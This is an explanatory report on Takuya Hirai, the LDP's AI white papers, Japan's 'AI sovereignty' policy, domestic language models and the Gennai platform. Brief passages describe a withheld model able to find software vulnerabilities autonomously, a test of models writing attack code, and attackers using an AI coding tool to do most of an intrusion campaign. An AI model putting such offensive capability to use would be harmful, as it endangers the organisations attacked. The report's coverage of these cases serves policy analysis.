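# Takuya Hirai on Japanese AI sovereignty, compute and domestic language models

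## Who Takuya Hirai is and how his party's AI papers are made

Takuya Hirai (born 1958) is a politician in Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) and was the country's first digital minister. He now leads the party's work on digital and AI policy. Since 2023, LDP committees have published a series of white papers on artificial intelligence that call for AI models that handle Japanese well, computing power located in Japan and better data, partly so that Japan depends less on a few US companies. In 2026 the party began to call its aim AI sovereignty (AI主権), meaning enough control over AI, continuity of service and bargaining power, without making everything domestically.

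### From digital minister to party policymaker

Hirai comes from Takamatsu, on the island of Shikoku. He ran Nishinippon Broadcasting, which he and his family own, before he won a seat in the lower house of the Diet, Japan's parliament, in 2000. On 1 September 2021 Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga's government opened the Digital Agency, which modernises the state's computer systems, and Hirai became its first minister. He left on 4 October. OpenAI released ChatGPT almost fourteen months later, so his influence on Japan's response to it has come through his party.

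By July 2026 Hirai chaired the LDP's special committee on the "digital nation", which drew up the strategy "Digital Nippon 2026: Responsible Agile Governance". *Japan's AI Future* (2026), the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan's notice of his press conference scheduled for 2 July, also described him as the party's digital policy chief. By October he headed the party's AI and Digital Society Promotion Headquarters, formerly the Headquarters for the Promotion of a Digital Society. The headquarters first met under its new name on 13 October, to hear Jack Clark, a co-founder of the US developer Anthropic, on cyberattacks that use AI.

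At the start of that meeting, Hirai said he thought it extremely likely that recent cyberattacks had involved AI, according to *自民党AI・デジタル社会推進本部が初会合* (Akinai, 2026), an article that draws on the party's notice. He added that generations who routinely use AI will differ from those who do not in their feeling for it and their sense of danger. His remarks did not directly address Japanese models or data centres.

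Only Hirai's speeches, interviews, posts and Diet remarks are his own words. A party paper is evidence of a position that he presented or backed. His colleagues' statements can be mistaken for his. The notice of his July press conference includes a warning that Japan could become an "AI colony", but the phrase came from Hisashi Matsumoto, the digital minister. Akihisa Shiozaki, another LDP lawmaker, said in January 2026 that Japan was not looking to compete head-to-head with US models such as GPT and Claude. Kwaak (2026), in *Japan not seeking domestic AI replacement of US foundation models*, called Shiozaki an architect of the party's AI policy.

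### Who drafts the papers

The LDP started on AI early in 2023. Yutaka Matsuo, in *生成AIの産業における可能性*, a slide deck on generative AI in industry, gives the date as 3 February. That day the party launched its Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AI, with Masaaki Taira in the chair and Shiozaki among the members. Matsuo is a University of Tokyo professor who chairs the government's AI Strategy Council. Taira puts the start in January. In an interview with the student newspaper Gakusei Shinbun, *Masaaki Taira, Member of the House of Representatives*, he listed the needs that the team had identified:

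- a supply of GPUs, the chips that run AI
- a domestically developed language model strong in Japanese
- datasets to offset the bias of AI developed overseas
- a better learning environment
- stronger data centres

Most of the later programme is already there, and Taira, not Hirai, led the team that produced it.

Taira later served as digital minister, and as Japan's first minister for cybersecurity, until October 2025, according to Kuramae and Ito's (2026) interview with him, *【平将明･自民サイバー本部長に聞く(上)】*. Under Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, he became chair of the party's subcommittee on AI and web3 (services built on blockchains). That subcommittee wrote the 2026 white paper. He also became acting head of the digital headquarters, a rank below its head, according to *平将明議員、高市内閣下で引き続きAI・Web3の担当者に*, by the cryptocurrency exchange bitbank.

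The English edition, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), lists three party bodies on its title page: the Policy Research Council, the digital headquarters and the subcommittee. The Policy Research Council examines government bills before the Cabinet submits them to the Diet, which is one reason ministries pay attention to a document that does not bind them.

### From hearing to government

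The work begins with hearings. The headquarters and the subcommittee held 26 meetings between 23 October 2025 and 23 April 2026, according to an annex to the Japanese text of the Liberal Democratic Party's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026). Ministries presented their plans at many of them. The telecommunications company NTT presented its language model tsuzumi on the same day that the economy ministry spoke about developing a domestic general-purpose model. Members also heard from the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI about AI for particular industries, and from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, about artificial general intelligence.

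Speakers from Anthropic, Google, Palantir and Visa, or their subsidiaries, took part in five of the sessions. The party therefore consulted several foreign suppliers while working out how to avoid excessive dependence on them. The sessions gave the drafters first-hand knowledge of the leading systems. They also let companies with a commercial interest, including NTT and Sakana AI, address the drafters before the text was final.

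Seven people from outside parliament made up a working group for the paper. They were a former chief officer of the Digital Agency, a professor at Hitotsubashi University, a researcher at the Institute of Geoeconomics and four lawyers, one of them also a chief executive. The recommendations usually name the ministry that should act. One, for example, is for the government to at least double the staff of the Cabinet Office's AI policy office.

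A smaller proposal, on Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), which evaluates the safety of AI systems, shows the process from hearing to publication. Members heard the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, on 26 November 2025 and saw a draft on 17 December. Two days later they issued the Liberal Democratic Party's *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), an emergency proposal in the names of the subcommittee and the headquarters. It called for an institute modelled on Britain's, with an increase in staff from 30 to 60 as a first step.

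The Cabinet Office replied with *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応* (roughly, "response in light of the LDP subcommittee's proposals"), which sets the party's text beside an instruction from Takaichi to aim for 200 people, as in Britain. This is better evidence of influence than the party's general claims, because the government names the proposal. Even so, the prime minister's target was more than three times the party's, and in May 2026 the subcommittee was still asking for more staff, higher pay and secure funding for the institute.

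The headquarters delivers its proposals formally. On 21 May 2026 Matsumoto met the headquarters and received "Digital Nippon 2026", according to the Digital Agency's *Received a Proposal on “Digital Nippon 2026” from the Liberal Democratic Party* (2026). The proposal is broader than the AI white paper and also covers digital talent, disaster management, finance on blockchains and the powers of the Digital Agency.

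Hirai's documented role is in this wider strategy. The Foreign Correspondents' Club says his special committee drafted it, while the Digital Agency attributes the proposal to the headquarters. Both accounts can be right if the committee wrote the text and the headquarters adopted it. His role in the strategy matters because the sovereignty argument appears in both documents. The newsletter Japan FinTech Observer, in *The LDP's "Digital Japan 2026" Policy Proposal* (2026), summarised the strategy as a move from "Sovereign AI", or owning a model, to "AI sovereignty". So there is good evidence that Hirai backs the idea, but much less that he devised it or chose its wording.

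### The papers and what came of them

The party has published four AI white papers:

- April 2023: the Liberal Democratic Party's *The AI White Paper* (2023) called for a new national AI strategy, domestic capacity to develop models, and wide use of AI in government.
- 2024: *AI White Paper 2024* presented a draft "Basic Act on the Promotion of Responsible AI", the work of volunteers from the project team's working group.
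- 2025: the third paper, by its successor's account, called for a new basic strategy and a command centre for AI policy, which the 2023 paper had already requested in similar words.
- 19 May 2026: *AI White Paper 2.0* set the goal of an "AI-driven nation" and replaced "Sovereign AI" with AI sovereignty.

The Liberal Democratic Party publishes the "Digital Nippon" series on digital policy as a whole alongside its AI papers. *デジタル・ニッポン 2024* (2024), for example, dealt with data strategy.

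In its 2026 white paper, the Liberal Democratic Party credits the first three white papers with the AI Strategy Council, large purchases of computing power, Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima AI Process (the G7's work on rules for advanced AI) and guidelines for AI businesses. The party concludes that the ideas in the papers have steadily become policy. It had already made a similar claim in December 2023, in *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言*, an emergency proposal on AI safety.

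The dates are consistent with this. By Matsuo's timeline, the AI Strategy Council first met on 11 May 2023, about a month after the first paper, and the economy ministry launched GENIAC, its support programme for developers of generative AI, on 2 February 2024. But in the same months GPT-4 was released, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida met OpenAI's chief executive, and Japan chaired the G7, any of which could have prompted the government to act. The government also announced the AISI on 21 December 2023, a week after the party's emergency proposal on AI safety. Officials can hardly have planned an institute in a week, so party and government were probably working in parallel.

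The party's strongest claim concerns the AI Promotion Act (Act No. 53 of 2025), which the Diet passed in May 2025. Its official title, given in the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), refers to promoting both the development and use of AI-related technology. The Digital Agency's *ガバメントAI（源内）の取組* (2026) describes it as a law that promotes innovation while addressing risk. Article 18 provides for a national AI plan, and the Cabinet adopted the first one on 23 December 2025. Article 13 covers guidelines, and Article 16 lets the government investigate problems, give companies guidance and advice, and ask them for information.

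The Liberal Democratic Party calls the working group's 2024 draft the foundation of this Act. In 2026, however, the subcommittee was still asking the Cabinet Office to consider stronger measures, including penalties, against malicious companies that ignore requests under Article 16. It also asked officials to keep studying a proposal from the 2024 draft that developers of AI important enough to count as social infrastructure should report on their safety arrangements. Both requests suggest that the Diet passed a milder law than the working group intended.

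### Models, GPUs and compute

The papers rely on a few technical ideas. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and estimates how likely each possible next token is. Tokens are words and fragments of words. The model writes by making these predictions one after another. In training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. A large language model (LLM) has billions of parameters.

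A foundation model is a large general model of language or other data, such as images, that developers adapt to many uses. They can train one from scratch, or take another company's released parameters, such as those of Meta's Llama, and continue the training with their own data. Continuing is far cheaper, but the result is still based on a foreign model. A "domestic model" is one that an organisation in Japan has developed in either way.

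Compute means the processors, mainly GPUs, and the data centres used to train and run AI models. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are chips originally designed to draw images. They perform many simple calculations at once, which suits them to training AI models because training consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and that work can be split into such calculations. AI chips perform more than 100 trillion calculations a second, according to slides from RIETI, a research institute under the economy ministry.

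By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six calculations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²² calculations. One chip doing 100 trillion calculations a second would take 19 years. A thousand chips would take a week in theory, but rather longer in practice because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Performance rises with the number of parameters, according to slides from the Matsuo Lab at the University of Tokyo, so a developer who wants a better model usually needs a bigger computer. The finished model also uses compute every time it answers a question.

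The project team understood the problem by April 2023. In its summary, the Liberal Democratic Party noted that foundation models need vast computing power, which is very expensive, and cited US plans to spend $2.6 billion on AI computing. It proposed that Japan expand its own computing facilities, such as the AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI), a public supercomputer, and that government and companies share them.

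## What AI sovereignty means and the case against dependence on US firms

A country may rely on foreign companies for its AI models, data centres and chips all at once, and any of these companies could interrupt the service. In its May 2026 white paper, the Liberal Democratic Party therefore applies AI sovereignty to the whole "AI stack": semiconductors, compute, cloud services, data, models, applications, communications and operations. The party seeks control, continuity and bargaining power across the stack as a whole, and aims to avoid excessive dependence on any one country or company.

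### Sovereignty without self-sufficiency

Three related terms mean something different. Sovereign AI, in the narrow sense that the party criticises, means developing and owning a domestic general-purpose foundation model. Full self-sufficiency means making every layer of the stack in Japan, including chips. Data sovereignty, which the white paper does not define, usually means that a country's own laws govern its data, often because the data stay on servers inside its borders. A hospital in Osaka could keep all its records in Japan, under Japanese control, and still rely on a US model to summarise them. The model's developer could then raise its price or withdraw it.

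The party proposes strategic autonomy rather than making everything at home, which it dismisses as "Made-in-Japan Fundamentalism". The government would choose the fields where losing control would do most harm, and the party names defence, critical infrastructure, public administration and frontier research. In these fields, Japan should be able to control its data, compute, models and operations, find substitutes for them and withstand a cut-off. Elsewhere, companies can use the best technology from any country. Under this approach, domestic production is one way to keep control, but it would be wasteful in some cases.

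The Liberal Democratic Party does not ask for purely Japanese systems, even in the four chosen fields. In defence, it wants some command systems to connect with allies' advanced software, while Japan keeps control of core functions such as storing sensitive data and setting the rules on who may see it. In research, it fears that Japan could lose its rights over data and discoveries if it relies heavily on foreign services, but also that closing itself off would isolate its scientists.

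News On Japan's *AI Sovereignty Key to Japan's Future Strategy* described this as a middle course between reliance on overseas suppliers and a closed domestic system, and said Shiozaki played a central role in compiling the proposals.

The party's definition gives no measure of when dependence becomes "excessive", such as a maximum share for one supplier or a number of days that a ministry must be able to work without that supplier. The white paper also opens its argument with a stronger demand, that other countries must not control the foundations of Japan's AI. Japan cannot meet that demand soon because it buys its AI chips from Nvidia, but it can plausibly meet the more modest definition.

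### Four premises

The case against relying on US firms has four premises:

1. Reliance sends money abroad.
2. A foreign company or government can cut off or restrict the service.
3. Use gives the supplier data, which improves its product and locks the customer in.
4. Foreign models carry foreign values.

The financial argument against dependence on US firms rests on Japan's digital deficit, the amount by which its payments abroad for digital services exceed its receipts. The deficit was about 5.4 trillion yen in 2023. It was 6.7 trillion yen in 2024, according to *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ* (2025), a slide deck by economy ministry official Tsuruoka, who warns that relying entirely on overseas AI could widen the gap.

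However, Tsuruoka traces the deficit to computing services, video streaming and online advertising. A Japanese language model would not reduce spending on foreign streaming or advertising, and its developer might well spend much of the budget on foreign chips and cloud services. The deficit also doesn't measure what buyers gain. A factory that pays ten million yen for a US service and saves thirty million by using it adds to the deficit but is better off. Tsuruoka argues more persuasively that Japan had little impact in the internet revolution and that AI is now changing which companies earn the profits. That is a reason to build products that foreigners will buy, but only sometimes a reason to replace imports.

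The premise that Japan could be cut off is harder to dismiss. A developer can end access to any model that runs on its own servers. The white paper contains no example of a US supplier doing this to Japan, and if one did, it would lose revenue and the US government would lose goodwill. But even a small risk can justify precautions where the damage would be great, as in air defence or the power grid.

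How Japan can protect itself against losing access to US models depends on who cuts it off. If one company withdraws its model, a ministry that already uses several can switch to another. If the US government orders all American companies to stop supplying Japan, having three American suppliers is no safer than having one. Japan would then need a domestic model or an open-weight one, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Nobody can remotely switch off a copy that a ministry runs on its own machines, though the ministry might have to do without updates.

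### Self-driving cars and lock-in

The party's best example for the lock-in premise is the self-driving car. Older systems follow rules written by engineers and rely on costly, detailed three-dimensional maps. Newer "end-to-end" systems need no such maps. They learn to turn camera images directly into steering and braking, and they improve as they collect driving data. A company with more cars on the road therefore gets more data and a better system, and so sells more cars.

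The Liberal Democratic Party believes foreign companies have already entered this loop. Tesla is training its self-driving system in Japan and other countries, and Waymo is collecting data for a planned taxi service in Tokyo. Britain's Wayve expects a Japanese manufacturer to sell cars with its system in fiscal 2027, and the Chinese companies Momenta, Huawei and Pony.ai are moving into mass production. Japanese developers have mostly stayed with maps and rules, which work on quiet, fixed routes but not in crowded cities. If that continues, the party warns in its English summary, "only foreign AI companies' models will grow smarter". Carmaking accounts for about 16% of Japan's exports and 8% of its jobs.

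The mechanism is plausible, but it depends on who keeps the recordings. A Japanese carmaker that installs Wayve's system could insist on owning the data or sharing it with others. The party itself proposes a common training platform so that carmakers and AI developers can share driving data. If a British company can bring its system to Japan, some of what the system learned elsewhere must also carry over, so the differences between Japanese roads and those abroad give a domestic rival only limited protection.

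As one remedy, the party asks for subsidies for people and businesses that buy self-driving cars, partly on grounds of economic security. But this could speed up the loop, because the proposal does not limit the subsidies to cars with Japanese AI. Foreign systems are likely to be on sale first, so public money could help their developers gather the data that the party wants Japanese developers to have.

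The example only partly applies to chatbots, because a customer can forbid a supplier by contract to train on its data. The party recommends this condition for the cloud AI services that universities use. Even if the supplier receives no data, the customer may still be locked in, because staff build their work around one product and moving is expensive. The party also sees a few foreign firms forming an oligopoly in middleware, the software that organises a company's data for AI, and wants domestic alternatives.

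### Whose values

A developer decides what a model is rewarded for during training, which affects the answers it tends to give. The Liberal Democratic Party wants users to be able to compare these objectives, and the criteria for judging them, across several models and choose between them. The party offers no evidence of how far US models push Japanese users towards foreign values.

This is the weakest of the four premises as an argument for domestic models, because the proposed remedy is to compare models, and Japanese evaluators can test a US model as well as a Japanese one. A Japanese model built on a foreign open model may also inherit some of its leanings, and Japanese people disagree about politics, religion and family life. The premise does support having a choice of models and a public body able to test them.

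### Strategic indispensability

Defence against dependence is half of the party's idea. The other half is strategic indispensability, which means holding parts of the supply chain that other countries cannot easily replace. Here the party points to hardware. Japanese companies have 28% of the world market for chipmaking equipment, second to the United States, and 53% of the market for key semiconductor materials, the largest share of any country, according to the Liberal Democratic Party. In narrower markets their position is much stronger:

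| Product | Japanese share of world market |
|---|---|
| Wafer-manufacturing equipment | 72% |
| Probers, which test chips on the wafer | 78% |
| Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits | 78% |
| Fluorine gas mixtures | 92% |
| Carbonyl sulfide | 97% |
| Buffer-coat films and rewiring materials | 98% |

The party concedes that Japan's shares of equipment markets are tending to fall. Even at their present level, they would be hard to use as leverage in a dispute over AI services. If a US developer withdrew a model and Japan responded by withholding photoresist, chip factories, many of them in Taiwan and South Korea, would suffer first, followed by Nvidia, the cloud companies and finally the developer. The model would keep running on chips its owner had already installed. Japan would lose the service in a day, while its retaliation would take months and disrupt its own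 chip supply and its neighbours'.

When an indispensable supplier uses its position as leverage, its customers have a reason to look elsewhere. In 2019, for example, Japan tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea, including photoresist, and the Korean government responded by funding domestic substitutes.

The shares are more useful before a dispute starts. A US government that needs Japanese materials has a reason to treat Japan well when it writes export rules, and Japan can raise access to AI in the same talks. This gives Japan some protection against a government's decision, but very little against a private company that changes its prices or decides a model is too dangerous to sell.

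### Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Mythos, from general release on security grounds and limited access to selected organisations. Mythos could find large numbers of previously unknown weaknesses in major software without human direction. Access mattered to a bank or a power company because it could use the model to find holes in its systems before an attacker did. Organisations without access had to wait for others to find and repair the faults.

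The Liberal Democratic Party responded in the white paper the next month by asking the National Cybersecurity Office to lead the use of Mythos and similar AI to protect banks and infrastructure operators, drawing on the knowledge and contacts of the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The white paper did not propose a way to guarantee access to Mythos or say whether any Japanese institution already had it.

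Party members had anticipated part of the problem. In December 2025, the Liberal Democratic Party proposed that developers around the world commission the AISI to test their most advanced models before release. The institute had signed a memorandum with Anthropic that October on evaluation methods and on following developments in the field. Neither the proposal nor the memorandum gave Japan a right to use a model that Anthropic withheld.

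Mythos illustrates how little the party's remedies can do at the frontier, though it is a poor example of a hostile cut-off, since Anthropic had a safety reason and did not single Japan out. Using several suppliers or building a domestic model helps only if one of the alternatives is as good as Mythos at finding weaknesses, and few developers anywhere could have matched it that spring. Japan's negotiating power came from what it could offer Anthropic, such as customers, competent testers and a trustworthy place to try the model, rather than from photoresist.

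Open-weight models would have been a weaker substitute. When the AISI tested how well models could develop attack code, the open-weight GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80 points out of 16, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.22, according to a headline that Akinai cites. GLM is also Chinese, so a ministry that adopted it to avoid depending on the United States would face a different security problem.

### Closer ties with Anthropic

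Hirai's headquarters has dealt with Anthropic directly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke there on 29 October 2025 about responsible AI, the company's products and its plans for the Japanese market, according to the annex to the white paper. At the hearing almost a year later, Clark described methods of AI-assisted attack and how the technology might develop. Hirai's reported remarks were about the threat. Akinai reports that other lawmakers present asked for closer cooperation between Anthropic, the National Cybersecurity Office and the AISI.

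They had good reason to ask. Some attackers use Anthropic's products, so the company can see attacks that the Japanese government cannot. In November 2025 it disclosed that a group had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. It judged with high confidence that the Chinese state backed the group. Such early warning is valuable to any government, but Anthropic also makes the model that the attackers misused, and it would like to sell Japan the defence.

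Such ties could reduce or deepen Japan's dependence, depending on what it can do without them. If the AISI learns to test models itself, has similar agreements with rival developers and secures written terms on early access and notice of changes, each tie adds to Japan's negotiating power. If officials only receive briefings and grow used to one company's tools, even friendly ties deepen dependence. The party's plan is closer to the first case, since the institute would begin by borrowing expertise from other bodies and later build its own. At the October hearing, lawmakers asked for cooperation, and Akinai reports no conditions attached to it.

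Hirai had a chance to set out his own view at the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan on 2 July 2026. In its advance notice, the club promised an explanation of how Japan could "chart its own path", but the notice does not record what he said. It also repeats Matsumoto's phrase "AI colony", which is a harsher claim than the white paper makes. Unlike a colony, which cannot choose its ruler, Japan can choose between competing suppliers and pass laws that bind them, even if it has fewer choices among the most advanced models.

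### The Cabinet adopts the idea

On 14 July, twelve days after the press conference, the Cabinet approved its second AI Basic Plan (MLex, *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty*, 2026). *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) makes it government policy to pursue an open "AI Sovereignty" that combines strategic autonomy with strategic indispensability, and it repeats the party's warning about excessive dependence on any particular country or company.

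The Cabinet's plan follows the party's white paper most closely on Gennai, the government's internal AI platform. In May the party had asked officials to present Gennai as a working model of AI sovereignty, because it lets them choose and run AI without relying too much on one company or foundation model. The Cabinet used almost the same words in July. Some of the thinking may have started with the ministries, which had taken part in the party's hearings, but the similar wording is strong evidence that the white paper influenced the plan.

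The Cabinet also changed the idea of AI sovereignty. It names government, defence and critical infrastructure as strategic fields but leaves out frontier research, although elsewhere it supports AI in science. It seeks autonomy across the whole chain "from minerals to software", a wider aim than the party's selective approach, but still expects to share the work with friendly countries. It promotes AI that reflects Japanese culture and customs, and it plans new ways to test performance and reliability.

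The investment figures the Cabinet Office cites are weighted heavily towards indispensability. It expects public and private investment of 68 trillion yen in semiconductors by fiscal 2040, compared with 23.1 trillion in vertical AI, which specialises in one industry or field, and 10.5 trillion in physical AI, which acts through robots and vehicles. Much of this projected investment would have to come from companies.

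The government still seeks foreign help with cybersecurity. Its June draft of the plan, written with models such as Mythos in mind, promised more cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026). A later Cabinet Office draft adds that officials will use high-performance AI to look for weaknesses in important government systems. If the best model for that work is American, the government will have to let a US company's product examine some of the systems it most wants to keep control of.

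## Japanese-language models and the data to train them

Ministries and companies in Japan can already buy US models that write fluent Japanese, so supporters of domestic models have to show what a Japanese one would add. They claim that it would handle Japanese better, fit Japanese law and culture, keep sensitive data safe and give Japan engineers who know how to build models. A SoftBank subsidiary and the Digital Agency, rather than Hirai, have made this case most fully, although his party has called for domestic development since 2023.

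### Better Japanese

Foreign developers train their models mostly on English text. Japanese makes up only a few per cent of their data, according to Hironobu Tamba (2024) in *SB Intuitionsにおける開発動向及び国産LLMの必要性*, a slide deck on the need for Japanese LLMs. Tamba was then president of SB Intuitions, the SoftBank subsidiary that trains the Sarashina models from scratch.

Tamba cites researchers at the Tokyo Institute of Technology and AIST, who found that training on extra Japanese text clearly improved translation between Japanese and English and answers to questions about Japan. A model could learn arithmetic, computer code and general knowledge from English. A Japanese model might therefore help an official who asks about the history of a local festival much more than one who wants a spreadsheet formula.

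The National Institute of Informatics (NII) has compared Japanese and foreign models directly. Its LLM-jp-4 models are open, and it trained them from scratch on about 11.7 trillion tokens. One of its tests was Japanese MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up, in which another AI model marks the answers out of ten. These are the scores in NII's project summary for the year to March 2026:

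| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | NII | 7.82 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | NII | 7.54 |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 7.33 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 7.29 |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 7.14 |

The fairest comparison is between the two models with 8 billion parameters, where NII's led by 0.4 points, a small margin on 80 questions marked by a machine. On llm-jp-eval, a broader collection of Japanese tests, NII's models scored only about the same as Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other foreign models are small, so the results support only the claim that Japanese developers can match foreign models of similar size. They are not evidence that a domestic model writes better Japanese than the best US models of 2026.

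SoftBank employees regularly used ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini, and Tamba admitted in SoftBank's *Sovereign AI as a growth driver* that their first reactions to Sarashina mini, a 70-billion-parameter model, were "tough". He said satisfaction rose after almost weekly updates, but gave no figures.

### Law, culture and official views

In September 2024 SB Intuitions asked its own model and a foreign one the same questions. The foreign model answered that someone who had come of age could smoke. That was wrong, because Japan lowered the age of majority from 20 to 18 in 2022 but kept the smoking age at 20. The foreign model also answered correctly that a department head should sit behind the taxi driver, but it put that seat on the left, whereas drivers in Japan sit on the right.

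Another of Tamba's examples weakens his case because both models were wrong. The company marked the foreign model wrong for naming Inō Tadataka as the first person to map all of Japan, and accepted its own model's answer, Nagakubo Sekisui, who published his map in 1779. Maps of the whole country existed centuries before either man.

The evidence is weak because it consists of a few questions chosen by a company that sells the alternative. Developers can also correct many of a model's legal errors by giving it the relevant statute when it answers, without retraining it. Gennai's legal research tool, Lawsy, already works from the text of the law.

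When Itsunori Onodera, then the LDP's policy chief, asked the Chinese model DeepSeek whether the Senkaku Islands were Japanese, it replied that they were Chinese, according to The Japan News' *Japan to develop domestic AI model with government support* (2025). Japan administers the islands, and China claims them. Officials said fear of such answers was one reason they backed a model by the Tokyo company Preferred Networks and the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology. The institute was to contribute Japanese text collected over about 20 years.

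The Digital Agency looks for the opposite fault when it selects models for Gennai. Its test has a category for Japanese values, views of history and the government's official positions, according to its *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026). The sample question, on the Meiji Restoration of 1868, is harmless. An official drafting an answer for the Diet needs the government's position, but could include it in the instructions to any model. A school or newspaper needs a model that can distinguish a government's position from a settled fact, which Japanese ownership doesn't guarantee.

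### Sensitive data

SoftBank warns that a company using a foreign model may accidentally send confidential information abroad. This risk depends mainly on where the model runs and what the contract allows.

In Gennai, for example, officials use Anthropic's Claude and Amazon's Nova, and may enter information at the middle of the government's three confidentiality levels, subject to their own ministry's rules. The models run on government cloud services inside Japan, and the contracts bar suppliers from training on what officials type or receive, according to the Digital Agency. US courts can still order American companies to hand over data they hold in other countries, so for the most sensitive material, a ministry would be safer running the model on a Japanese company's machines or its own.

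Hospitals worry about sending patient records to a cloud service, so the data centre company Sakura internet led a project to build a medical model that hospitals could run without records leaving the building. According to Sakura internet's project summary, a team at the Institute of Science Tokyo built it by further training Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The model counts as domestic even though it started from Chinese and American ones. The project is a strong argument for running models locally, but a much weaker one for training them from scratch.

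### Knowing how to build models

Tamba's best argument for a large domestic model is that small models depend on it. SB Intuitions first built a "teacher" model with 460 billion parameters, which contains a lot of knowledge but is slow and expensive to run. Through a technique called distillation, the company then used the teacher to generate training material for the smaller "student" model that customers use. If the teacher is foreign, its owner may change the licence, and Japanese developers could lose the freedom to make new students.

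This worry is well founded for closed models, because developers such as OpenAI forbid customers to use their output to train competing models. It is less serious for open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen3, because their developers cannot withdraw the licence from people who follow its terms. The remaining risk is that these developers may stop releasing new open-weight versions. A Japanese teacher model would protect against that, but Japan has to decide how much to spend on this protection.

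SoftBank would still offer customers overseas models for general writing and summaries, and Sarashina for confidential or specifically Japanese work.

The argument about skills holds even if Japanese models don't outperform their rivals. Engineers who have trained a model from scratch can judge a supplier's claims, repair a model when support ends and teach others. But this benefit spreads only if developers share what they learn. A company that keeps its methods secret may train excellent engineers without teaching the rest of the country much. NII, by contrast, published LLM-jp-4's training text, its method of splitting text into tokens and its development recipe, so any Japanese university can study them.

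### How far to compete with the largest models

In 2023 the Liberal Democratic Party proposed that Japan supply suitable Japanese-language data to improve both domestic and foreign models, and that the government lead the creation of Japanese corpora, the large collections of text used for training. To illustrate bias in training data, the party showed a foreign image generator's pictures of "Shrines of Japan". It also wanted developers to learn by using overseas platforms while the state supported domestic skills.

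By May 2026 the Liberal Democratic Party was calling domestic production a means to AI sovereignty rather than an end. It favoured specialised, or vertical, AI and physical AI for robots and vehicles. The party argues that a latecomer can still compete in vertical AI because success depends heavily on an industry's data, working knowledge and procedures. It cites a forecast that the Japanese market will reach about 3 trillion yen by 2030. It also concedes that general-purpose models may one day replace specialised ones. A company can protect itself by keeping its data and procedures separate from the model, so that it can switch when a better one appears.

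Akihisa Shiozaki, one of the party's leading AI policymakers, said in January 2026 that models trained in Japan for specific uses should complement foreign general-purpose ones, Kwaak reported. Masaaki Taira, another leading AI policymaker in the party, drew the same conclusion, warning in May against competing directly with the largest models.

The government's biggest AI model project is hard to reconcile with that advice. In December 2025 Prime Minister Takaichi told the economy minister to develop a trustworthy domestic general-purpose foundation model for physical AI, according to the Digital Agency. The economy ministry has budgeted 387.3 billion yen for the project in fiscal 2026. The model is to be multimodal, meaning it handles data such as images as well as text, and companies would adapt it to their own robots.

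The Liberal Democratic Party wants the project to produce a platform for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, by 2027. The platform should match the top models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used composite of AI tests. By 2029 the model should be able to do real-world tasks, including specialist work.

There is a reasonable case for this ambition. A robot needs a capable general model to clear up a flooded kitchen, because it must understand an instruction, make a plan and change the plan when something breaks. Such a model could also learn from the abundant skilled work in Japan's factories.

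But the index is a poor measure of success. It mostly tests written work such as reasoning and coding, so a model could score well and still be unable to pick up a wet glass. The Japan News reported that US and Chinese models dominated the index in September 2025. Their developers keep raising the level a Japanese model would have to reach, and trying to match them by 2027 would be the head-on contest that Taira warned against.

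The money is also concentrated in one company. On 30 June 2026 the ministry chose Noetra, a new company led by SoftBank, to receive about 390 billion yen in fiscal 2026, according to *打造國產 AI 日本政府將金援軟銀「AI 專案」* (TechNews, 2026). That is roughly the project's whole budget for the year. A party that warns against excessive dependence on any one company should want other Japanese developers to have access to the resulting model, on terms that Noetra cannot change at will.

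### The Gennai trial

The Digital Agency is running a smaller but more useful test of domestic models by giving them to officials for daily work. It began in December 2025 with a translation tool that Preferred Networks had trained from scratch, and it invited Japanese companies and research institutes to offer language models.

Applicants had to supply benchmark results comparing their model with leading foreign models, explain how they had obtained their training data legally and provide the model free until March 2027. They also had to say whether they had trained it from scratch or built on another model. The agency accepted both.

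The Digital Agency's online test drew on 50 questions that the companies had not seen. One sample question asks for the contents of a "Tokyo Digital Security Treaty" of 2018, which does not exist, to see whether the model will invent them. Another asks which nationality is the laziest. A third asks what is wrong with banning ice cream because drownings rise when ice cream sales rise. Each company got different questions, chosen at random, which made it harder to prepare answers but harder to compare the models fairly.

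The agency chose seven models in March 2026, by the count in *Japan's Digital Agency Selects 7 Domestic LLMs for Government AI Platform*. In May it signed contracts for five:

- NTT Data's tsuzumi 2
- SoftBank's Sarashina3 mini
- NEC's cotomi v3
- Fujitsu's Takane 32B
- Preferred Networks' PLaMo 2.0 Prime

Fujitsu developed the Takane line with the Canadian company Cohere, starting from Cohere's model. The other four companies say they trained their model lines from scratch. Customer Cloud, which announced in March that it had been selected, is not on the list of contracts.

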